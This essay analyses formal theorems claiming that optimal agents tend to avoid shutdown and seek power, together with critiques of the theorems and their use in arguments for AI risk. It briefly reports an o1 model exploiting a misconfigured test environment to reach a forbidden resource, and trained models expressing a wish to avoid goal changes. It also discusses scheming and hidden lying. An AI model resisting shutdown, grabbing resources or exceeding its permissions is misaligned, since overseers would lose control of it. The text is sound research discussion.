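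Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state *x* in which the agent can stay forever. Suppose the agent can reach *x* with certainty from *s*, and can do the same for at least one other state in which it can stay forever. If **e**ₓ stands for spending all one's time at *x*, then

P(RSD(*s*) without **e**ₓ, average) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P({**e**ₓ}, average)

For most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than *x* is at least as good as ending up at *x*. If the agent can also settle in a third state, the reverse does not hold. The corollary needs few conditions because the smaller set contains only *x*. Swapping *x* with the other state gives the required copy of that set, and the larger set already includes every remaining option.

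Neither result determines which action the agent takes first. To draw a conclusion about actions, Turner and colleagues return to two branches that don't overlap, which they call a fork in the road. If one action's long-run options contain a copy of the other's, that action tends to be optimal (Theorem 6.13) and tends to seek POWER (Proposition 6.12, the average-reward counterpart of Proposition 6.6). They think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

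They also expect to find matching sets of options in many of the environments that researchers use for reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward), because these environments tend to be regular. A robot that can move reliably among three similar rooms, for example, has three matching sets of long-run options, one in each room.

An agent that maximizes average reward is an idealization, and the results for it extend only partly to agents that discount future reward. POWER changes continuously as the discount rate γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The paper leaves the corresponding question about the probability that an action is optimal to future work. If a single reward function gives one option a strictly higher average reward than another, that option is also preferred under discounting once γ is close enough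 to 1, but how close depends on the reward function.

### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Suppose shutdown puts the agent in a terminal state, *off*, and the agent can also settle with certainty in at least two other states. By Corollary 6.14, an agent that maximizes average reward tends to end up somewhere other than *off*. It can't pass through *off* on the way there, as it could an ordinary state, because nothing leads out of a terminal state. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown entirely.

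The only fact about shutdown that the argument uses is that the agent can't leave it. The result would be the same for a state in which a robot has finished its work and stays in its charging dock for good. In both cases, the agent has one option if it enters the state and many if it doesn't.

Turner and colleagues also apply the corollary to Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but discard its score, so any assignment of rewards to states counts as a possible goal. In the position they consider, going left takes the player into a ghost, which rules out the many outcomes that are possible if the player stays alive. Most reward functions therefore favour not going left, even though most of them are nothing like the real score.

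The "game over" screen shows the final position, so a player who dies somewhere else reaches a different screen. Some of the outcomes counted in favour of staying alive may therefore be later deaths. The corollary shows that most reward functions favour not dying immediately in this position. Many of them could still favour dying a few moves later.

Turner and colleagues also go further than their theorems. They suggest that real-world agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could, and they conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The first suggestion depends heavily on the agent being able to prevent deactivation, because the corollary assumes that the agent has some way to settle elsewhere with certainty. The corollary would not apply if people had an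 off switch that the agent could neither block nor escape.

### Which environments qualify

A critic who posts under the name Ofer questioned Turner about the theorems' conditions in long exchanges on online forums. One of Ofer's main objections was that the theorems generally don't apply to random environments. In a version of Pac-Man where at least one ghost always moves at random, the ghost's position is part of the state, so a player who is still alive can't be certain of reaching any particular final screen. Corollary 6.14 requires at least two states in which the agent can settle with certainty, and this player has none. The more general copy condition also fails. Dying now leads to one screen for certain, while every policy that survives the next move has some chance of ending on each of many screens, and no relabelling turns one into the other.

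The paper's conditions support Ofer on this version of Pac-Man, but they allow some randomness. Suppose one action flips a fair coin to decide between two final states. A second action lets the agent choose between two other fair coins, each with its own two final states. Swapping the first coin's final states with those of one of the other coins gives an exact copy of the first action's lottery among the second action's options, so Theorem 6.13 applies. If the first coin lands heads 51% of the time, however, no relabelling can match it to a fair coin, and the theorem doesn't apply.

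Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the copy condition hard to satisfy, and they leave sets of options that are "almost similar" to future work. Turner expected the theorems to almost hold in environments that almost have the right symmetries, because changing the odds slightly should only slightly change how often an action is optimal. Turner gave only a rough sketch of this argument, for rewards drawn uniformly at random. It is plausible for the coin that lands heads 51% of the time, but less obviously so for the random ghost, which makes the outcomes of surviving very different in form from the outcome of dying.

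Another of Ofer's examples separates keeping options open from avoiding shutdown. A car is on a one-way street with five places. At each place it can park permanently or drive on to the next, and the last place represents shutdown. If all five places have different rewards, parking at the first is best in only a fifth of the permutations of those rewards. Most reward functions therefore favour driving on, even though the car then loses the option of parking at the first place. The same is true at the second and third places. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the car's POWER falls at every move, from 5/6 at the first place to 4/5 at the second and eventually to 1/2 at the last.

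Turner replied that this street doesn't meet the fork condition. A car that waits can still reach every place it could reach by driving on, so the two sets of options overlap. Theorem 6.13 still applies to where the car ends up, and the last place is best in only a fifth of the permutations. So an agent can give up POWER at almost every step and still avoid shutdown.

Ofer also warned that the theorems may not apply where the agent can move in loops. The conditions do allow loops, and the paper's main example contains one, but each loop in the smaller set of options needs an equivalent in the larger set. An agent that cycles through three states spends a third of its time in each, and relabelling can only turn this into another even split among three states. If the larger set has no such split, it does not contain a copy of the smaller set.

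Ofer claimed that the theorems don't apply in any state where the agent can take a reversible action. This is correct for the fork argument, because an agent that can undo an action can still reach everything it could reach before, so the two branches overlap. The paper also proves that reversible moves make little difference to POWER for a farsighted agent. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ.

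The claim does not hold for the second part of Proposition 6.9, though. Suppose an agent at home can go to a café, from which it must return home, or to a library, where it can stay or return home. Swapping the café with the library turns every reward function that favours the café into one that favours the library. The proposition therefore applies at every discount rate, even though the agent can undo both trips.

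The two also disagreed about a robot in a room with a vase. According to the paper, Proposition 6.9 "suggests" that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it reduces the robot's options. Ofer objected that many reward functions are indifferent to the vase. Swapping each state in which the vase is intact with the matching state in which it is broken also turns any reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase.

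Turner replied that his claim was about breaking the vase immediately, since a robot that leaves it intact can still break it later. But he accepted that Ofer was right about whether the robot eventually breaks the vase when γ = 1. If the robot can finish at any of ten spots, with the vase either intact or broken, the vase is broken in ten of the twenty possible final states. Neither half has an advantage, so an agent that leaves the vase intact to keep its options open may have no tendency to preserve it in the end.

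Ofer complained more broadly that readers couldn't tell what the theorems prove. Ofer counted about 20 definitions, building on one another, that readers had to understand first, and said the paper lacked a reasonably simple description of the environments the theorems apply to. Turner agreed that the conditions needed a clearer explanation and offered the rule about forks, which the paper now includes. He had concentrated on survival because it meets the no-overlap condition automatically, since a dead agent can't reach any outcome open to a living one. He also said that, apart from limitations he had already acknowledged, he could almost always use the theorems to reason about new environments he imagined.

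Turner's experience shows that the theorems are useful for the kinds of environment he thinks about, but it doesn't show how many real situations satisfy the theorems' conditions, and the paper gives no estimate. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney makes a similar point about all the power-seeking theorems published so far. They rely on substantial assumptions about the agent's situation and assume that its goal is a sum of separate rewards over time. Tarsney concludes that such results can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

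Ofer also worried that the title could make readers think the paper proves a core argument for AI risk. Turner agreed that nobody should cite the paper as proof of that argument, but thought he had already hedged enough. In their conclusion, Turner and colleagues caution that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the whole state, and that trained policies are rarely optimal. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

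## How the theorems entered the case for AI risk

Writers on AI risk were already citing Turner's work before the 2021 theorems came out. Carlsmith (2021) cited it in a footnote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He tried to set out a complete argument for catastrophe one step at a time, so it is fairly easy to see which step the theorems were meant to support.

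### Six claims about AI by 2070

Carlsmith's argument consists of six claims, each of which assumes the ones before it. The first is that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand the world well enough to foresee what power over people would let them do. The second is that people will have strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some of the systems in use will seek power on a scale that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will, in total, permanently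 disempower nearly all of humanity. The sixth is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

None of the six claims requires an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith separates five things that people may mean by AI "taking off". Capabilities might rise very quickly, or faster than past trends would have predicted. One group or one AI system might end up far ahead of everyone else. AI systems might speed up AI progress until growth becomes explosive, which he calls an intelligence explosion. Or a single system might improve itself over and over. One can happen without the others. Progress could be fast, for example, while several developers stay level with one another. Carlsmith assumes none of the five. He thinks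 they can all make an important difference, but that "serious risks can arise without them, too".

In his account, AI systems get much of their power from people who find them useful. He compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and work for food and entertainment. At first, scientists keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory. But if the chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic or help someone win a senate race, some people would use them despite the risk, and those who refused would fall behind. As people relied on them more, it would not be surprising if they found chances to take power for themselves. The last steps of the argument concern the combined effect of many such cases, so no single system has to defeat everyone.

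Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, quotes the conclusion of the abridged version of his report. He wrote that version for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which was co-edited by Thorstad, a critic of the argument. The conclusion moves from strong incentives to build AI agents, to the difficulty of stopping them from seeking power, to the failure of efforts to correct the problem. It doesn't mention an intelligence explosion either.

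### Instrumental convergence and the number of options

The footnote on Turner's work is attached to Carlsmith's explanation of why an AI system with the wrong objectives would seek power at all. Many malfunctions don't involve seeking power. Carlsmith's example is a system that manages an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but the system isn't hacking into other computers or resisting people who try to remove it from control of the grid.

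His version of the instrumental convergence thesis connects the two kinds of failure. He argues that if a system of the kind he describes sometimes misbehaves because it is planning in pursuit of problematic objectives, we should expect by default that on some inputs it would also seek power in ways its designers did not intend. He counts every physically possible input, including those the system will never receive.

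This claim differs in form from the theorems. Turner and his co-authors fix a situation and count the goals for which keeping options open is best. Carlsmith fixes a system, with whatever objectives it has, and asks whether it would seek power in at least one possible situation. His claim could therefore be true even if seeking power is rarely worthwhile. He considers the objection that most humans are not especially power-hungry. He replies that devoting themselves to starting a billion-dollar company makes little sense for most people, because the returns to the effort are too low, but that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

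The basic reason Carlsmith gives is that power is extremely useful for achieving objectives, "almost by definition". A footnote to this phrase in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* refers readers to Turner's paper, cited by its original date of 2019, for "a formal version of a similar argument". In the next paragraph, which is even closer to the theorems, he argues that an agent that prefers some outcomes to others is more likely to have a preferred one available if it has more options, other things being equal. He suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking".

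The phrase "almost by definition" fits POWER itself but not the incentive to seek it, which depends on the environment. In the college example, most reward functions favour skipping the state with the most POWER.

Carlsmith also supports the thesis with Bostrom's list of useful aims and with an experiment on trained agents. OpenAI had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated space containing movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to keep the seekers out of their room by moving blocks and locking them in place. The seekers then learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders learned to take the ramp into the room first and lock it there. The hiders had no obvious direct use for the ramp, but they gained by keeping it from the seekers. Carlsmith warns that the environment is very simple,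 that it isn't clear how much planning the agents did, and that nobody was training them to leave resources alone.

Carlsmith calls the thesis an empirical claim, so it could be false of the systems people build. A grid system might plan carefully how to send all the electricity to one town and never consider plans that involve seeking power. Training could produce such a system, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they observe. Carlsmith doubts that this is easy, because the system would have to keep ignoring plans it could recognise as useful. But he names this part of the argument as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. He also set out to avoid relying on models in which an agent maximizes a utility function, and the agents in the theorems are maximizers. The theorems therefore formalise an argument about idealised agents that is, as the footnote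 says, "similar" to his but not the same.

### Three uses of the theorems

People have used the theorems to answer the objection that fear of power-seeking AI is anthropomorphic, to illustrate an intuition formally, and to support predictions about what AI systems will do.

Turner and colleagues present their paper as a contribution to the dispute about anthropomorphism. Its abstract contrasts researchers who suspect that intelligent agents would have incentives to seek power with others who point out that such agents need not have human-like power-seeking instincts. The theorems suit this purpose because their agents have a reward function and no instincts, so any tendency to keep their options open must come from how the environment is arranged. Russell had already made this point with a single example, the coffee robot. The theorems add a count of how many goals favour keeping options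 open, at least in the environments they cover, which is closer to what Zador had asked about. They have no bearing on LeCun's expectation that designers would build in safeguards.

Carlsmith answers the same charge without the theorems. He writes that the case for risk rests on power being useful for pursuing objectives, though some critics argue as if it were that AI systems will seek power because humans do. He also sees a better objection in what these critics say, which is that humans evolved without anyone trying to prevent them from seeking power, while AI developers can try to prevent it in their systems and may not find it very hard. The theorems can't settle how hard it would be because they don't model training.

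His footnote uses the theorems as an illustration, giving the reader a formal counterpart to an argument already made in words. Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, used the paper in a similar way to explain convergent instrumental goals to colleagues, especially those who work on reinforcement learning. She told Turner that a formal NeurIPS paper was "a much better reference for that audience than Basic AI Drives", Omohundro's 2008 paper. This is plausible, since the paper uses Markov decision processes, the standard models in reinforcement learning. But she also valued the paper for convincing machine learning researchers that alignment is hard, which requires more than an illustration. She hoped that convincing them would prepare the ground for an agreement not to build artificial general intelligence. In a later exchange with Turner, she apologised for how one of her talks had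 presented his work, explaining that she had wanted a one-sentence summary and had not phrased it carefully.

Ofer had advised against using the paper for outreach, even if NeurIPS accepted it. Ofer thought people might wrongly believe that it formalises the instrumental convergence thesis, and said that a prominent critic of AI safety arguments seemed to have got that impression from an earlier version. According to Ofer, the theorems address only one of the aims on Bostrom's list, self-preservation, in the form of avoiding terminal states.

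Carlsmith gave the theorems a larger role in a March 2022 talk for Harvard Effective Altruism. During questions, someone asked why anyone should believe in instrumental convergence, and he gave three reasons. First, one can go through kinds of power, such as technology or energy, and ask which objectives they would help with. Second, humans like money, and one can ask whether that is a quirk of the species or a result of being an agent with aims. Third, he cited Turner's formal results, which he summarised as showing that, for a large class of objectives, a system optimizing them has a strong reason to reach states with many more options. He explained that if an agent ranks final states, it can reach more of them from a position with more options.

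This is evidence, though he presents it modestly, as the last of three reasons to worry. His explanation fairly describes a fork between two branches that share no final states, but it leaves out the symmetry the branches need. A commenter below the transcript asked whether he understood the main theorems and which environments they apply to.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a stronger claim for the theorems. They argue that a system trained first on large amounts of data and then with rewards based on human feedback is likely to end up planning towards misaligned goals of broad scope, meaning goals that extend over long periods, large scales or many kinds of task. Their conclusion that the system would seek power depends on the claim that many goals give it a reason to do so. In their March 2025 revision, they credit Turner's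 2021 paper with a "formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis" and summarise the result as a proof that, in many kinds of environment, the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions usually head for states with more power.

Ofer's objection applies to the phrase about a formal statement, but the summary is also less precise than the theorems. The 2021 results compare reward functions within an orbit and don't require them to be drawn at random. Optimal agents tend to move to states with more POWER only if the environment meets further conditions, such as branches that don't overlap.

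Ngo and colleagues also cite later work that extends this result to some agents that are not optimal and to agents with learned goals, and they add evidence from language models. In one set of text-based games, models fine-tuned to maximize the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. In other tests, larger models with more training on human feedback expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals. OpenAI's o1 model found a mistake in the configuration of its test environment and used it to reach a resource it wasn't supposed to have and finish its task in an unintended way. These observations of trained systems bear more directly on the paper's conclusion than a theorem about optimal policies does, but they come from a small number of settings and can't show how common power-seeking would be across possible goals.

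Turner made a bolder suggestion after reading a draft of the 2021 report. He told its author that it seemed to overlook important formal hints from his research. If developers trained a generally intelligent agent on a series of small tasks, he wrote, his theorems proved that seeking power was probably the best way to solve each one. The agent might notice the pattern, form a general idea of power and begin to pursue it. He compared power-seeking to the edge detectors that image-recognition networks often develop in their early layers, which he expected to help with many labelling tasks, as power helps with many goals. He described these thoughts as very rough.

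The suggestion about small tasks is indirect evidence, and it goes well beyond what the theorems prove. Developers choose training tasks for a purpose, so the tasks may not be typical of all the ways to assign rewards. The theorems also don't show that an agent that solves many tasks by keeping its options open would come to value power outside those tasks.

### Five premises between the theorems and a prediction

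The theorems are enough to show that power-seeking needs no human instincts, but predicting how real AI systems will behave takes more. Suppose a company has an AI system run its warehouses, and someone predicts that it will probably resist shutdown and take control away from its operators. In the earlier model with a thousand final states, shutdown is best in only one of every thousand orderings of the rewards. Getting from that fraction to the prediction requires five premises.

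1. The theorems hold in environments relevantly like ours. The warehouses and the world around them must contain sets of outcomes that match in the way the theorems require, or closely enough for the results to carry over. The system must also have some reliable way to end up somewhere other than *off*.
2. Counting reward functions tells us which goals are likely. The other 999 orderings are possible goals, and most of them may be goals that no training process would ever produce. Their number matters to the prediction only if training doesn't strongly favour the exceptions.
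3. The results survive without optimality. The theorems describe the best policy for each reward function. The warehouse system has limited knowledge and computing time, and may not find that policy.
4. Trained systems have goals of the kind the theorems describe. The system must behave roughly as if it assigned a value to every state and cared about the distant future. It might instead have learned a goal that ends with today's deliveries, or a collection of habits with no overall goal.
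5. Keeping options open means taking power from people. The system could avoid *off* by hiding copies of itself on other computers. It could also do its job so well that nobody wants to switch it off, which would leave the operators in charge.

The prediction depends on all five, because each covers a different gap between the model and the warehouse. If one is false, the theorems don't support the prediction, though it could still be true for other reasons. Carlsmith's argument would then lose a footnote and one of the three reasons he gave at Harvard.

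His report uses a different form of the counting premise. He asks what to expect from a system whose objectives are already problematic, and treats the difficulty of aligning AI as a separate premise. His argument therefore depends on the share of problematic learned goals that favour seeking power. An orbit contains both harmless and harmful goals, and the theorems don't establish how the majority that favours seeking power divides between them.

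Ngo and colleagues have reason to doubt that learned goals resemble a random sample, because they expect training to favour goals that consistently go along with high reward. They think this selection could make resource-seeking more likely. Many real tasks require resources, so training might repeatedly reinforce acquiring them until it became a goal in its own right. If so, the system would seek resources regardless of how many possible reward functions favour doing so.

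### Why the premises leave out an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would affect how capable AI systems become, how soon, and how far one of them gets ahead of the others. The five premises are about whether AI systems would have a motive to take power from people, and whether they would act on it. The theorems don't involve any growth in ability. Each model has one agent, a fixed set of states and a fixed set of actions, and the best policy is the same whether the agent acquired its skills in a week or over thirty years. Ngo and colleagues mention that AI is already speeding up AI research, but as a reason to analyse the risks early rather than as a step in their argument.

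An intelligence explosion would still make two of the premises easier to defend. A system that had improved itself many times might come closer to optimal behaviour, as Omohundro expected. A system with no rivals could also acquire power at little risk, so keeping its options open would be more likely to come at people's expense. If many systems had similar abilities, a defender of the argument would need other grounds for both premises.

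Slower progress also gives people more chances to catch an AI system seeking power while it is still weak enough to stop. Carlsmith calls such cases "warning shots" and thinks it would be too optimistic to rely on them. People may notice a problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, for instance, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems should also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, so developers might see fewer warning shots even if the systems' objectives had not improved.

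## Whether counting reward functions says what goals AI systems will have

The second of the five premises is that we can learn which goals AI systems are likely to have by counting reward functions. Turner and colleagues don't claim this outright. They write that someone with no other information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power wherever their conditions hold. They add that people do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they suspect this may not be enough, since the reward functions in an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

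In the model with a thousand final states, *off* is best in one ordering out of a thousand. Suppose each reward function that favours *off* is *w* times as likely to come out of the design process as each of the others. The chance of getting one that favours *off* is then

*w*/(*w* + 999)

This probability is 0.1% when *w* is 1, 50% when *w* is 999, and about 99.9% when *w* is a million. The theorems don't specify *w*, but a value of a million is not unreasonable, because someone who wants a robot to switch itself off at the end of a shift writes a reward function for that purpose rather than drawing one at random.

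### Permuted values and actual agents

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the omission of designers' choices "designer neutrality". People want to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will make. In his view, a result that ignores them shows at most that designers should use some judgement.

He considers two ways to read a claim about most permutations. If the claim is about how a particular agent will behave, what the agent would have done under permuted rewards is irrelevant, because an agent in the model maximizes the reward it expects, and its expectations already reflect any uncertainty about the rewards. If the claim is about how the agent might have turned out, it needs a further assumption that slightly different designers or surroundings could easily have produced the permuted rewards.

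In the 2026 revision, Thorstad works through this using an environment from Turner's paper. An agent can switch itself off, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right, and it can't leave a room once inside. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. The agent can stay in either inner state on the right, but in only one on the left.

Thorstad's agent values shutdown at 3, the two inner states on the left at 2 each, the two on the right at 1 each, and the remaining three states at 0, so it shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, the agent goes right, and if we swap it with one of the 2s, the agent can go left. There are 1,680 different ways to assign these eight numbers to the eight states. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average, shutdown is the only best option in 321 of them, another option beats it in 1,210, and it ties for best in the remaining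 149.

None of this changes what the agent with the original values does. Thorstad argues that the count is worrying only if one thinks the agent was lucky to get those values and could easily have had others from the list. Turner's model can't support that view, because it includes no training or learning of values.

Thorstad then applies the same reasoning to himself. Suppose he can help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and he values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who mildly approves of robbery and thinks helping old ladies is terrible. It isn't plausible that he could easily have been that person, even with different parents, different genes and a different upbringing. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 possible orderings. Helping ranks first in only 6 of them, so a crime ranks first in three quarters. With 99 crimes on the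 list, a crime would rank first in 99% of orderings, but the longer list hardly changes the chance that Thorstad commits one.

This is a sound objection to treating the count as a probability, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have good values. People have long experience of how other people turn out, but no comparable experience with systems far more capable than any now in use. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would need much less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, but a system could reach that conclusion without acting on it. In the 2024 paper, he says that anyone who expects such a system to lack moral motivation has to argue for it, but so does anyone who expects it to have enough.

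In 2023, a commenter on markov's post *Stampy's AI Safety Info* made the related point that the theorems describe a collection of agents, each with its own reward function, but developers don't pick from that collection at random. Much of training, including training on human feedback, is an effort to concentrate probability on the reward functions people like.

The commenter's example is a game that lasts up to a million steps, in which the agent can quit at any step. Each reward function rewards quitting at one particular step and nothing else. At step 436, one reward function favours quitting and 999,564 favour carrying on. Developers can still train an agent to quit at step 436 by choosing the reward function that rewards quitting then. Similarly, a room with a few extra atoms has vastly more possible states than the same room without them, yet nobody expects an agent to prefer it for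 that reason. Jannes Elstner, who wrote the site's answer on the theorems, agreed that Turner's results alone don't show that an individual agent will probably seek power.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise a different argument that infers how likely an outcome is from the number of ways it could happen. Carlsmith discussed this argument in a later report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. A schemer could have any of a wide variety of goals, the argument goes, while a system that isn't scheming must have benign ones, so there are more possible schemers. Belrose and Pope compare this with an argument that neural networks can't generalise. There are far more ways to fit a set of training examples and get everything else wrong than to fit them and get the rest right,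 so by that reasoning trained networks should fail on new examples, but they usually do well.

One reply is that networks generalise partly because researchers spent years developing methods to prevent overfitting, and nobody has yet solved scheming in the same way. This is a fair reason not to feel reassured by the comparison, but it also implies that the training methods, rather than the number of possibilities, determined how the networks behaved. Belrose and Pope were not writing about Turner's theorems, but premise 2 needs the same step from counting possibilities to predicting behaviour.

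### Redrawing the states

Counting orderings requires a list of states to assign rewards to, and a different list can reverse the result. Thorstad shows this by replacing the single shutdown state in the two-room example with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network. Nothing harmful happens there. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By Proposition 6.9, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland, at every discount rate.

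In the model with a thousand final states, *off* was best in 0.1% of orderings. If we make the same change there, replacing *off* with 8,991 sheep-counting states and keeping the other 999 final states, the best state is in Dreamland in 90% of orderings.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then teaching AI systems about Dreamland would easily remove the danger. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the dream states are and value them all about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer. But if thousands of similar states should count for no more than one, we can infer little from shutdown being a single state about how likely an agent is to avoid it.

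Ofer had raised a similar problem years earlier. Suppose a student writes about every action they take in a blog that nobody reads, and the model includes the blog's contents in the state. Two different sequences of actions can then never lead to the same state, because the blogs differ. If the student chooses between two actions ten times, there are 1,024 possible final states, and each first action leaves 512 of them reachable, so neither keeps more options open. In a tree that keeps branching like this forever, every state has the same POWER if rewards are independent and identically distributed. Including the blog therefore removes any tendency to seek power, even though the blog affects nothing else in the student's life.

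Turner, who says he once shared the worry, replied in *MDPs are not subjective*. When developers train an agent, they decide how to encode its observations and available actions. The world then determines what follows each action, so nothing about the model has to be imagined. The suggestion that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is really five googolplex different states is a false claim about the encoding. Turner accepts that if it were true, an optimal agent would tend to die immediately, because dying would give the agent so many choices. He would presumably answer Dreamland by accepting Thorstad's first option, provided that the agent's encoding distinguishes all those dream states.

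Another critic objected that the argument still depends on an arbitrary choice, now the choice of encoding. The critic said that a version of Pac-Man with three states, one for the ghost, one for the start and one for living happily ever after, would show no tendency to stay alive. Turner agreed that an environment needn't have a unique encoding. He said that predictions should combine how the environment works with beliefs about which encodings developers will use and which reward functions they will choose with each encoding. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but he did not claim to have shown it.

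Ofer still found it strange that a record that influences nothing could make instrumental convergence disappear, and pointed out that a security camera in the room could keep the same record as the blog. Turner answered that a camera stops recording an agent's choices when the agent dies, while Ofer's log has to keep recording them. He also accepted the main result, that if the state contains a complete log, one can write a reward function for any sequence of actions, so most reward functions favour nothing in particular. He expected power-seeking to survive among the goals people would actually give an AI system, because those goals have much more structure.

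Ofer's example of a sales chatbot is closer to the language models now in use. If the state is all the text that the customer and the chatbot have written, and the chatbot can keep writing after the customer leaves, POWER is again the same everywhere. Turner agreed, and concluded that most goals defined over such text don't favour any particular kind of message. The theorems therefore give no general reason to expect power-seeking here, although a goal about something outside the text might still provide one.

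Turner's defence answers the objection that anyone can draw the states however they like, but it also changes what the theorems can contribute to a prediction. Ofer suggested weighting each reward function by how likely people are to meet an AI system that pursues it, with more weight on simple ones. Turner replied that one could calculate POWER with that weighting. This is reasonable, but the prediction would then depend mostly on the weighting instead of on the count of permutations.

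### Rewards for features

Turner later tried to restrict the count to goals people might plausibly specify. Most permutations of a real objective look nothing like one, because they give a high reward to one state and a low reward to a nearly identical one for no reason. Developers reward things they can observe, such as a touchdown, a solved Rubik's cube or the dots that Pac-Man eats. So Turner described each state by a list of features and made the reward a weighted sum of them. Permutations then shuffle the feature weights instead of the rewards of individual states.

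In one of his examples, going left leads to two final states and going right leads to three. The only shape on the left is a triangle, while the right has a circle and a star. If the agent's reward depends only on the shape it is standing on, going right is at least tied for best in two thirds of the orderings of the three shapes' weights. His earlier theorem guaranteed only half.

Features can also weaken the tendency or remove it. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, half the orderings favour survival and half favour death, even where counting individual states would favour survival by a thousand to one. In another example, the reward depends on the agent's coordinates, which are negative on the left and positive on the right. A reward function with two negative weights sends the agent left, and swapping the weights still sends it left. The theorem's condition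 fails because no relabelling of the features turns the options on the left into those on the right.

In Dreamland, if a goal depends only on the number of sheep counted, all dream states with the same number of sheep are worth the same, and adding more of them changes nothing. This gives Turner a principled way to take Thorstad's second option and keep counting reward functions. But the same reasoning also merges many of the ways of staying alive. A warehouse system has an enormous number of possible futures, but if its goal depends on only a handful of differences among them, shutdown is compared with a handful of alternatives, not thousands.

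Turner's most realistic case is a thought experiment about the strategy game StarCraft II. Developers reward an agent at the end of each game according to the resources it holds, with a weight for each kind.

| Weights on the resources | What Turner expects from training |
|---|---|
| All zero | The agent learns nothing and soon loses to any reasonable opponent |
| All negative | The agent throws its resources away and then has no reason to care whether it loses |
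| At least one positive | The agent stays alive and gathers as much of that resource as it can |

Whether power-seeking is typical here depends on which weights are plausible. The designers' intentions don't support Thorstad's argument in this case, because people usually build systems to obtain something and would be much more likely to choose a positive weight than to reward a system for throwing everything away. Taking those intentions into account can therefore make power-seeking look either more or less likely.

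According to Turner, the counting argument works within a set of plausible goals if, whenever one of them favours the smaller set of outcomes, the required permutation turns it into another plausible goal that favours the larger set. He thought that the ways people specify objectives are flexible enough to meet this condition in the appropriate situations. This isn't obvious for a goal such as "shut down when an operator asks". Swapping its rewards might produce "shut down unless an operator asks", which is just as easy to state but nobody would want.

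### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, proposed a more ambitious fix. They accept that a trained agent's goal may differ from the reward its developers used, and that training shapes the goal, so it isn't chosen at random from all possible goals. They therefore count only the goals that fit what the agent did in training.

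Training states are the states the agent visited during training, and unseen states are all the others. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent takes the best available action in each training state. The set includes the reward function the developers used, and usually many others.

Their example is the video game CoinRun. During training, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fits both reward functions that value the coin and those that value the end of the level. They cite an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, and the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

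The trained agent now faces a state it never saw in training, where one action shuts it down. That action leads with certainty to a terminal state, which the agent also never saw in training. The other actions lead to different states, some of which are recurrent, and the agent can reach these with certainty and return to them repeatedly. The terminal state gives a reward only once, whereas terminal states in Turner's models give one at every step.

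The argument compares that single payment with repeated payments from a recurrent state. Let *V* be the expected number of visits to the recurrent state under a policy that keeps returning to it, with later visits discounted:

*V* = E[I₁ + γI₂ + γ²I₃ + …]

Here I*ₜ* is 1 if the agent is in the recurrent state at step *t* and 0 otherwise. On the same scale, shutting down immediately counts as one visit to the terminal state. *V* grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it exceeds 1 when γ is high enough. If the agent reaches a state in three steps and can stay there, *V* exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.62. If the agent can be there only every tenth step, γ has to be above about 0.93.

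Suppose shutting down is best when the terminal state has reward *a* and the recurrent state has reward *b*. Then *a* must be at least *V* times *b*, so *a* is larger than *b*. If the two rewards are swapped, returning to the recurrent state is worth at least *V* times *a*, which is more than *a*. Shutting down is then worth only *b*, so it is no longer best.

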